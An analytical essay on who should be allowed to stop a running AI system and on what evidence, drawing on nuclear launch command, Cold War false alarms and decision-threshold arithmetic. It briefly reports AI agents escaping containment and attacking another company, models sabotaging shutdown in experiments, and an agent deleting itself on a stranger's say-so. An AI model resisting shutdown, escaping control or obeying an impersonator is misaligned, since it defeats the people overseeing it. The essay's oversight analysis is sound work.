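# Stopping AI systems and launching nuclear weapons: does the difference in reversibility justify a lower threshold for stopping?

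## What it takes to authorize a launch and to authorize a stop

An engineer on night duty at an AI company believes that one of its systems is doing serious harm, such as breaking into another firm's computers and copying data. May she switch it off without anyone else's approval? If she does, and her managers think she was mistaken, who may switch it back on?

Governments require many checks before a nuclear launch, largely because nobody can call the missile back. If that is why launches need heavy checks, stopping an AI system would seem to need lighter ones, since engineers can usually turn it back on. Perhaps one worried engineer is enough. But stopping a system can also do damage. A hospital may depend on it, the engineer may be wrong, or the person using her login may be an attacker who wants the system down.

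The question became practical in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) had broken out of containment and compromised another company. By late August, the research institute LawAI noted, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced containment failures. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a model shut down in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

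### Stops, restarts and mistakes

A *stop* is any act that halts or restricts a running AI system, from suspending one account to cutting the power to a building. A *restart* returns a stopped system to operation, in full or in stages. *Stop authority* is the recognised power to order a stop and have others carry it out. An employee who can only urge her manager to act does not have it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the power to halt a system from inside an AI company from the ability to recommend a halt or publish concerns.

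A decision about whether to stop an AI system can go wrong in two ways. A *false stop* halts a system that was not dangerous, and a *missed stop* is a failure to halt one that was. Both terms depend on whether the system was actually dangerous, which may become known only later, so an engineer can act reasonably on what she knows at the time and still order a false stop.

An act is *recoverable* if people can undo it later and can bear the losses it causes. They do not get back the time or what they lost in between. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Companies could drill again after the moratorium, but for those two firms the stop was hardly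 recoverable.

### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders make two demands of a nuclear arsenal. The weapons must always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, because otherwise an enemy might hope to strike first and escape retaliation. They must also never launch by accident or on the order of someone without that authority. War on the Rocks and most later writers credit the American political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the *always/never dilemma*. The two demands conflict because the codes, locks and second signatures that make an unauthorized launch harder can also fail when the order is real and the telephone lines are down. Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear command, wrote that the American commands "have been asked to do the impossible," in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

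Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe one compromise. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time to reach him. Up to seven senior commanders held such advance permission, which specialists call pre-delegation, at some point between his administration and Gerald Ford's. Pre-delegation served the "always" side, since killing the president would no longer prevent the weapons from being used. It weakened the "never" side, because a commander who can act while cut off from Washington must already hold everything a valid order requires, and so he can make an invalid order look valid to everyone below him. It also weakened civilian control of the weapons, which Feaver and Geers count as a third demand.

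Authorizing a stop involves the same tension, because a stop must always work when the system is dangerous and must never happen when it is not. An engineer who can halt a system alone can also halt it in a panic or out of spite, and a thief with her password can halt it too. Requiring a second person's approval makes these unjustified stops harder, but it also makes a justified stop harder if that person is asleep.

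Escalators have this problem too. In February 2026, Perez reports, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked red stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. An emergency stop is abrupt enough to injure riders, and Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Boston ran a publicity campaign after the Davis death, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. This is only one incident, but it fits the guess that publicity makes people more likely to use the stop. The fear of pranks also had some basis. One British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of its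 passenger alarms in 2018.

AI systems have both resisted shutdown and shut down for someone who had no authority to order it. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, covering more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models of 2025 or earlier, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The set-ups were artificial, so the results show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. In an actual deployment, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

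An important difference between launching a nuclear weapon and stopping an AI system is the *default*, meaning what happens if nobody decides in time. A missile stays in its silo and does no damage, but a dangerous AI system that is already running goes on doing damage, which could lead to the worst outcome.

### Who must agree, and how sure they must be

"It should be easy to stop an AI system" can be a claim about the *authorization threshold*, which is how many people, of what rank, must agree before anyone acts. It can also be about the *evidence threshold*, which is how likely the danger must be before the act is justified.

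The authority needed to order a stop and the grounds needed to justify it can vary separately. Anyone may press the stop button on a London escalator, but the railway byelaws allow it only in an emergency and punish misuse with a fine. Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 required the authority of national regulators, but the American regulator ordered it within days of the second crash, on preliminary evidence and before any finding of cause.

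Organizations often set the authorization threshold with a *k-of-n rule*, under which an act goes ahead if at least k of n designated people or sensors call for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give examples of both extremes. Before a rocket launch every station must agree, so a single "no-go" stops the launch. On a Toyota assembly line any one worker can pull a cord and stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. These rules don't specify how sure each person must be, so two careless people can satisfy a two-person rule as easily as two careful ones.

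People still confuse how many people must approve a decision with how much evidence it requires. This is probably because adding a signatory tends to raise both thresholds, since there is one more person to convince. As a result, people talk past each other. Someone proposes that any engineer on duty should be able to halt a system, and a critic replies that nobody should cut off a hospital's software on a hunch. Both can be right, because a company could let any engineer act alone and still require her to have seen the system do something specific and dangerous.

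Much of the 2026 debate has settled who holds the power to stop an AI system, but not what evidence should justify using it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models in June, the company had to withdraw them from everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint about that episode: the government had enormous power over such models and no coherent standard for when to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had already listed two separate research questions: who should control an "Off Switch" and when they should press it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) still found both unclear. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says that people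 would have to decide whether to use one, and Hall adds that they might have to do so before they have all the information.

Missing authority appears to be a common reason that AI systems are not stopped. Perez used two language models to code some 1,400 entries from a public database of AI harms and kept 1,213 of them. In about 80% nobody stopped the system. In 632 of these unstopped cases, he judged that a stop was feasible but that no one had the means or the power to carry it out, and 506 of the 632 lacked legal or institutional authority. That count depends heavily on his decision to class deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law. Among agentic systems, 30 of 35 cases instead lacked the technology for a stop. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so the results are weak evidence about the kind of system that prompted the bills.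 They do suggest that changing who may order a stop will achieve nothing where nobody has built a way to stop the system.

### Three claims about stopping

The case for letting fewer people stop an AI system, on weaker evidence, rests on three claims.

1. A stop is recoverable and a launch is not (the recoverability claim).
2. Stopping should therefore need less authority than launching (the launch comparison).
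3. Stopping should need less authority than restarting the system or letting it run on (the restart comparison).

Most stops that come to mind are recoverable, but there are exceptions, and some are terrible. In July 2013 a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked for the night on a slope in Quebec. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. That engine had been supplying air to the brakes, so the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. For AI in particular, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, argues that compulsory kill switches would themselves endanger critical infrastructure.

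The launch comparison is easier to accept, but "less authority" has to mean lower rank at the moment of decision. In the United States one person, the president, can order a nuclear launch, and a stop can't require fewer than one person. Feaver and Geers offer some support for a lower threshold. They find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive nuclear weapons, partly because an unauthorized use of one might do less harm. But they also advise caution about pre-delegating authority over cyber weapons, partly because the effects of a cyber attack often pass or can be reversed. With less at stake, the risks of handing out authority early are harder to justify. So whether people can undo the harm a stop would prevent matters as much as whether they can undo the stop.

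Even if the recoverability claim and the launch comparison are both correct, the restart comparison does not follow from them. A company could let any two directors halt a model and any single engineer restart it. Stopping would then take less authority than launching a nuclear weapon, since two directors rank far below a head of state, but more authority than restarting. The launch comparison would hold and the restart comparison would fail, without contradiction.

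A restart can usually be undone too, by stopping the system again, so reversibility alone does not justify a lower threshold for stopping than for restarting. The lower threshold also needs the premise that a dangerous system left running can do irreparable damage, while leaving a safe system idle mostly wastes time and money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives grounds for the first half. Other people and systems may already have acted on what the original system produced, and switching it off will not reverse that. The second half depends on what the system does. It probably holds for an agent that writes marketing copy but is doubtful for one that dispatches ambulances.

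Some industries set a higher threshold for restarting work than for stopping it, both in who may decide and in what they must find. On US offshore oil platforms, everyone has the authority to stop work in the face of imminent danger, according to the training company OSHAcademy. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform determines that the danger is absent or over, and someone must document that decision in writing. AI law has little comparable. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explained when a halted system may resume.

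Letting a system keep running is a harder comparison, because ordinarily nobody authorizes it. Since continuing requires no signatures, a stop cannot require fewer, and the only way to make continuing harder than stopping is to change the default. The Metropolitan Railway in London did this in its 1898 rule book. A driver who ran over a warning detonator had to stop, and if no further signal came, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. OpenAI now has a similar arrangement for its own agents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When its monitoring raises an alarm, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the system to keep running, so a responder who is still undecided must pause it.

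## Nuclear launch and the steps that can be taken back

A nuclear launch is the last in a series of steps, and people can undo all the earlier ones. If reversibility justifies a lower threshold for acting, the thresholds in American nuclear command should rise over the series. Junior officers would order the early steps on weak evidence, and the launch would need someone senior who was nearly certain. During the Cold War, the rank of the person in charge did rise in roughly this way, but the number of people who had to agree did not.

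### From a warning to a launch

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it lifts off, and radars later track the missile. For an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, puts the first radar contact at about ten minutes after launch. The military wants both signals because a natural event that resembles a missile on a heat sensor is unlikely to resemble one on radar.

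An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alarms. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. In October 1979 a radar misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military aide at the White House, who later said he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes," according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

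At that time officers assessed a warning in up to three telephone conferences. Duty officers at the command posts held a "missile display conference" whenever the sensors picked up something unusual. If the threat looked possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could direct the first steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. Four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, and no warning had ever led to a missile attack conference.

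Meanwhile the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the ICBMs, could start protecting its aircraft, which were easy targets on the ground. Crews first ran to their planes and started the engines. SAC could then send the planes up under *positive control*, which meant that they flew to a set point outside enemy territory and turned back unless they had received a further, authenticated order to attack. If the radios failed, the bombers came home. SAC could therefore launch its bombers on a doubtful warning without starting a war. The United States took its bombers off daily alert in 1991, so this step would take much longer today because crews would have to load the weapons first.

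Only the president can now order a nuclear attack. He picks from a list of strike options that an aide carries near him, and proves who he is with a code on a card. Knight-Boyle reports that a command centre could send his order out within a minute and that ICBMs could leave their silos as little as two minutes after it arrived. Submarines would need about 15 minutes. If enemy missiles were on the way, he would have less than ten minutes to decide.

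Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs. Once the order is out, any two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys, so at least four crews would have to refuse to prevent a launch. A submarine launch reportedly needs four particular officers to take part, which should mean that any one of them could block it. All these officers can check that the order is genuine, but from a bunker or a submarine they have almost no way to check that it is justified.

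### Why nobody can call a missile back

Test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio to destroy a missile that strayed. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) refused to fit them to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets would find a way to set them all off, according to a passage from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, also worried that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons. In the terms of the always/never dilemma, SAC accepted a higher risk of an unintended nuclear strike to make its missiles more likely to work when ordered.

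The physicist Sherman Frankel thought that engineers could deal with this danger. His *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) proposed storing a random 32-bit number in each missile, so that a satellite could destroy the missile by transmitting the same number. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so an enemy guessing at random would have roughly one chance in 43 million if the receiver allowed 100 attempts. Spies were a harder problem because they might steal the number, so Frankel suggested another code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver once the president had irrevocably decided to attack.

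Disarming the warhead by radio would have been simpler, but Frankel thought this could not be the only method, because the other country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed. Undoing a launch would have meant destroying the weapon and letting the other country's leaders see that it was gone. He even considered a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, which satellites could detect by its X-rays.

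Frankel also argued that the people who could order a launch should hold the destruct codes, because only they could say whether a launch was authorized. This seems to conflict with the idea that stopping should need less authority, but destroying a missile is also irreversible, and a mistaken destruct order during a real war would be as final as a mistaken launch.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that a country that launched a weapon by accident would immediately try to destroy it. Nearly two decades later, Frankel found no sign that the US had built any means of doing so. According to Knight-Boyle's 2025 account, nobody can disarm or recall the missiles once they have left. Analysts still argue about how much this matters. In an exchange that the Arms Control Association published, a critic objected that the physicist Frank von Hippel had given no evidence for his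 claim that no system exists to deal with a mistaken launch. The critic also defended keeping the option to launch while enemy missiles are in flight, because it complicates an attacker's plans. Von Hippel replied that the military ranks covering every target above avoiding a mistaken launch.

### Who could order each step

| Step | Who could order it during the Cold War | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
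| Send crews to the bombers and start the engines | A duty controller at SAC | Yes, within minutes |
| Send up fighters and flying command posts | Regional commands | Yes, within hours |
| Send up bombers under positive control | The commander of SAC | Yes, until they receive an attack order |
| Launch missiles | The president, and for some years a few commanders with advance permission | No |

People also needed more evidence when the stakes were higher. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in a computer at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, began replacing zeros with twos in messages that reported the number of incoming missiles. SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter,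 SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. No SAC aircraft left its parking place, and the alert ended 33 minutes after the first false display. In another memorandum that month, which Time quotes, Brown promised nobody would take "irretrievable actions" on ambiguous computer information.

So nuclear command did accept lower rank and weaker evidence for a step that people could take back. The same pattern is harder to find in the number of people who must agree. One controller could get the engines running, but starting a nuclear war also takes only one person's decision, the president's. The president needs other people to carry out the order, and Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked questions if a president had called him out of the blue. Officers must also refuse an illegal order, but the president does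 not legally need anyone's agreement. President Truman took the decision into his own hands partly because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" making it. He cared more about rank and civilian control than about requiring more people to agree.

Planners also sometimes lowered the rank needed for the irreversible step. Eisenhower gave his commanders advance permissions, and standing orders from 1957 to 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson had those orders rewritten, and the last formal advance permission apparently ended in 1992. Kehler attributed this retreat to the risks coming to outweigh the benefits. Better warning systems and communications also made it easier to keep the decision with the president. Still, for decades planners accepted a lower threshold for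 an irreversible act because they thought the consequences of waiting could be irreversible too.

A launch on warning also seems to require too little evidence. Odom argued in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify firing missiles on their signal (National Security Archive, 2019). Three former heads of Strategic Command have since urged the US to drop the option, partly because of false alarms, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. They worry that the deadline would determine the decision more than the quality of the evidence, since a president who expects to lose the ICBMs in ten minutes can't wait until he is sure.

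### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

In the best-known American false alarm, test software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live warning display, and the same attack appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war also took off, without him or the defense secretary aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

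Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally, and their direct feeds showed no launches. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference judged that the attack was not real. These details come from Brown's report to Carter. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Odom recommended showing the president this report.

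Accounts differ on whether the bombers were involved. Brown wrote that the US had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and had not raised the alert of any nuclear forces. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that the bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his report was secret and detailed, and later writers may have confused this alarm with the one in June 1980, when the crews did start their engines.

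Sources also disagree about which false alarm prompted a series of telephone calls. Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 incoming missiles. In a second call Odom put the number at 2,200, and in a third he said that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates connected the calls with the exercise software, which would date them to November 1979. Kimball puts them in June 1980. June may be the better guess, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the chip was filling the displays with twos.

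The aircraft could land, and NORAD could change its procedures. It prohibited connecting the test computer to the live system without coordination and warning. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test system but did not get one for lack of money. In June 1980 it launched no fighters, presumably because it had learned from the earlier incident.

The Soviet reaction was harder to undo. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." American officials argued for weeks about the reply, in which they called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting, and Moscow answered that it was not satisfactory. Launching a few aircraft needlessly had slightly worsened relations that were already poor.

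A bigger alert could have done more damage. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing, ready their own, and set off a chain reaction. A US defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. This possibility challenges the idea that a step does little harm if it can be taken back. The US could tell its bomber crews to switch off their engines, but it could not reverse any decision Moscow had made in the meantime.

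People can also be slow to undo a step that took seconds. On 3 June 1980 the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for hours. In 2018, when an employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent residents a missile warning, the state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to text them a correction.

Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Partly for reasons like these, SAC raised its evidence threshold after June 1980. Until then, a duty officer had to alert the bomber force on any sign of missiles. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's message with the direct data from the sensors. That comparison could take very little time, and it would have exposed the faulty chip.

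Brown concluded that the system had worked in November, because people had caught the computer's mistake. But Scott Sagan argued that if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. The safeguards did work that morning, but one success in a calm period is weak evidence of how they would have worked in a crisis.

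In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the security scholar Herbert Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies all the data that a real attack would. But the live sensors showed nothing, so the AI's conclusion would probably have depended on whether it received their direct feeds or only NORAD's processed picture.

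### Which AI decision is like a launch?

Some writers think comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads more than it helps. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies could cause catastrophes and depend on scarce physical inputs, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. But dozens of private firms develop AI, and anyone can download many of the models. A nuclear power station can also run without bomb-grade uranium, whereas the same AI model might help one person find a medicine and another make a nerve agent. These are good reasons to doubt that governments can contain AI as they contained the bomb. They matter less to a company deciding what to do about a system on its own computers, where there is something like a chain of command.

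Even there, it is unclear which of the company's decisions corresponds to a launch. One candidate is the emergency stop, which would also be rare and urgent, and the people carrying it out would need to know that the order was genuine. An AI company could borrow the codes and two-person crews used for launches. American nuclear policy also treats ending a strike as seriously as starting one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by the retired general John Shanahan, cites US doctrine that groups the execution of nuclear weapons with their termination, destruction and disablement. Lin quotes an American commitment to keep a human involved in the president's decisions to begin and end nuclear use.

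An AI stop switch resembles a missile's destruct system mostly in its security risk. Most AI stops are closer to starting a bomber's engines than to firing a missile, because an engineer can take the precaution on doubtful data and her colleagues can reverse it if she was wrong. Strategic Air Command feared that an enemy could get the destruct codes, and that fear also applies to a switch that could shut off every customer at once. It applies much less to a switch that suspends one account. A company could closely guard the switch that affects every customer and still let one engineer suspend a single account.

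Deploying or restarting an AI system is in one respect more like a nuclear launch than stopping one is, because it starts something that might do irreparable harm. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an AI equivalent of the "permissive action link," the electronic lock that stops people who have a nuclear weapon from using it without a code. An AI equivalent would presumably control who may run a system, so it would make starting harder but not stopping.

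But a company can usually stop a deployed system again, so most deployments are more like sending up bombers under positive control, provided that the stop works and somebody uses it in time. The company could copy the bombers more closely by making a restarted system shut down after a few hours unless an authorized person renewed its permission. This would suit an experimental agent but could be disastrous for hospital software, which would stop if that person fell asleep. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is closer to firing a missile, since nobody can collect all the copies.

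Frankel noticed that being able to undo a decision might change how people behave beforehand. With a destruct command, leaders would have about 20 more minutes to check whether a warning was real, so a threat to launch on warning would be more believable. He also raised, but doubted, the objection that a president might use the command to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons. An AI company that trusts its off switch might similarly deploy a riskier system, or restart one sooner. If the switch then failed, the company would be worse off than if it had never relied on the switch.

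The remaining candidate is a failure to stop, and the atomic bombings of 1945 are a surprisingly close precedent. Knight-Boyle found that Truman did not initiate the order to bomb Hiroshima. In July 1945 the War Department gave the air force a list of targets and ordered it to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described the president's role as "one of noninterference." On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Until then, the bombing was set to continue unless someone intervened, and presidential control of nuclear weapons began when Truman reversed that default.

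A harmful AI system that is already running has the same default. But a failure to stop is hard to treat like a launch, because there is no obvious moment to ask for approval. Nearly every AI system is running right now, and almost all of them are probably better left running, so requiring a president's level of approval for each would be absurd.

An alarm can force somebody to decide whether to let an AI system keep running. Missile alarms forced a decision too, because a missile display conference ended only when NORAD's commander had judged whether the data showed a threat. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does the same for its agents. For a system that could do irreparable damage, letting it run on after an alarm, or restarting it before anyone has explained the alarm, is probably the closest match to a nuclear launch.

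Waiting has different consequences in the two cases. A president who waits to see whether a warning is real can still retaliate later with missiles from submarines at sea, but a company that waits while an agent copies itself onto other people's computers may lose the ability to stop it.

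## What false and missed stops cost, and how many people should have to agree

Suppose the engineer on duty thinks there is a one in 200 chance that an AI agent is breaking into another company's computers. That suspicion is too weak to justify firing a missile, but it may be strong enough to justify stopping the agent, depending on how much worse it would be to let a dangerous agent run than to stop a harmless one.

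### How likely the danger must be

Call the cost of a false stop C, the cost of a missed stop L, and the probability that the system is dangerous p. If the engineer stops the system, she pays C only if it was safe, so stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If she lets it run, she pays L only if it was dangerous, so her expected cost is p × L. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

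p > C / (C + L)

If a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, stopping is justified when the chance that the agent is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The engineer puts that chance at 1 in 200, or 0.5%, so she should stop the agent even though it is almost certainly harmless.

For a nuclear launch, by contrast, acting by mistake is worse than failing to act, because a president who waits can still retaliate from submarines. If a mistaken launch is 1,000 times worse than waiting through a real attack, he should launch only when he is more than 99.9% sure the attack is real. Planners who feared that a first strike would destroy their ability to retaliate thought the two mistakes were closer to equally bad. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

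Doctors use the same formula. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

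The medical version defines the two losses more precisely. *The threshold model revisited* compares the four outcomes of treating or not treating a patient who may or may not be ill. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* then defines the benefit of treatment as the difference it makes to a sick patient, and the harm as the difference it makes to a healthy one. For AI, L should likewise include only the damage that a stop would prevent. If a stop would prevent only the last tenth of an agent's damage, L in the example falls from 1,000 to 100 and the threshold for stopping rises to about 1%.

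Two papers from October 2026 make similar corrections for smaller failures. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) considers whether to stop an AI agent that seems to be failing at a task and start afresh. Even a perfect alarm is useless if the fresh attempt would fail too. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting a robot is still worthwhile. It includes the reset and the new attempt in the cost of a false alarm, and a company should likewise include the cost of restarting in C.

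A single threshold for every AI system would therefore be a mistake. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that designers must be able to change it as the stakes change. If wrongly switching off an ambulance dispatcher does 100 units of harm and a missed stop still does 1,000, the engineer should be about 9% sure that the system needs stopping before she stops it.

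The formula is less precise than it looks, because nobody knows L within a factor of ten for a system that might do something unprecedented, and few people can tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% one. A company that stops at 0.1% accepts up to 1,000 false stops for every real one. After that many, its staff may no longer believe the alarms, as Harold Brown feared after the NORAD failures, and C should include that loss of trust.

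A false or missed stop may also affect the engineer differently from everyone else. Perez notes that whoever profits from a system may lack an incentive to interrupt it. If an engineer would lose her job over a false stop but share the blame for a missed one with the whole firm, she may reasonably wait until the danger is more likely than not. Toyota's rule against punishing workers who pull the cord brings the worker's interests closer to the factory's.

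### Restarting uses the same line

An investigation after a stop changes p, but C and L may stay about the same. The company should restart the system when p falls below C / (C + L). With the costs in the first example, it should be at least 99.9% sure that the system is safe. The same rule therefore justifies stopping on a weak suspicion and requires strong assurance before restarting. If the company stopped the system when p was 0.1% and restarted it when p was 5%, it would have to stop it again immediately.

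The company should have met this same standard before the alarm, or the system should not have been running, however demanding it sounds as a condition for restarting. How much new evidence the company needs depends on how high the alarm raised the risk. If the risk rose only to 0.2%, a check that halves it is enough. If it rose to 10%, the company needs evidence that is about 110 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

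The harm from keeping a system off can also change over time. A hospital might manage on paper for a day but struggle badly after a week. If another day offline does 20 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for keeping the system off rises to about 2%, and restarting may become right without any new evidence about the danger.

### One officer, two or three

The formula sets the evidence threshold. To see how it affects the authorization threshold, suppose three officers review every alarm. Each approves a warranted stop with probability 0.9 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.05, and their errors are independent. One alarm in 100 is real. The last column of the table assumes that an attacker trying to shut the system down has a 2% chance of controlling each officer's login.

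| Officers who must agree | Chance that a warranted stop happens | Chance that an unwarranted stop happens | Missed stops in 10,000 alarms | False stops in 10,000 alarms | Chance that the attacker can force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0.1 | 1,412 | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 2.8 | 72 | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 27.1 | 1 | 0.0008% |

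Letting any one of the three officers stop the system, instead of requiring two, prevents 2.7 missed stops and causes 1,340 more false ones. That is about 500 false stops for each missed stop avoided, so letting one officer decide is best only if a missed stop is more than about 500 times as bad as a false one. Requiring all three to agree is best only if a missed stop is less than about three times as bad. Requiring two is best between those ratios.

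These break-even points are evidence thresholds. When one officer votes to stop and two vote against, the chance that the danger is real falls from 1% to about 0.2%. That is still above the 0.1% threshold that applies if a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, so the company should follow the one worried officer even though her colleagues are probably right. With two votes to stop, the chance is about 26%, and with three it is 98%, so requiring another officer to agree also raises the evidence threshold.

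Better alarms would make it easier to justify trusting one person to stop the system. If one alarm in ten were real, letting any one of three people stop the system would do the least expected harm once a missed stop was about 45 times as harmful as a false one. If only one in 1,000 were real, a missed stop would have to be about 5,000 times as harmful.

Letting any engineer stop the system is also very different from letting any one of three do so. If 50 engineers with the same error rates all looked at the same harmless system, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would stop it. The attacker would have a 64% chance of controlling at least one login. A company can avoid most of these risks by giving the power only to whoever is on duty.

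An attacker might instead try to keep a dangerous system running by locking officers out of their accounts. If he has a 2% chance of locking out each officer, he has a 5.9% chance of blocking a three-of-three stop, because locking out any one of them is enough. Under two-of-three he has to lock out at least two, and his chance falls to 0.12%, the same as his chance of forcing a stop with stolen logins. Two-of-three is the natural choice for a company equally worried about both attacks.

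A forced stop probably does more harm than the average false stop, since an attacker can choose the worst moment. If an attacker shuts down a hospital's software during a major emergency, the harm, C, may be hundreds of times what it would be on a quiet night.

### When the officers make the same mistake

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the officers err independently. They may all look at the same dashboard, or all know that their manager wants the system to stay up. If all three make the same judgement, right or wrong, in one case out of five, missed stops under the one-of-three rule rise from 0.1 to about 2 per 10,000 alarms. False stops under the two-of-three rule roughly double, from 72 to 156. The ratio of 500 doesn't change, because a shared mistake leads to the same outcome under every rule. But the choice of rule matters less, and it wouldn't matter if the officers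 always agreed.

Shared logins do more damage. If there is a 1% chance that someone breaks into the company's single sign-on system and gets all three accounts at once, the chance of a forced stop under two-of-three rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, which removes most of the protection from the second signature.

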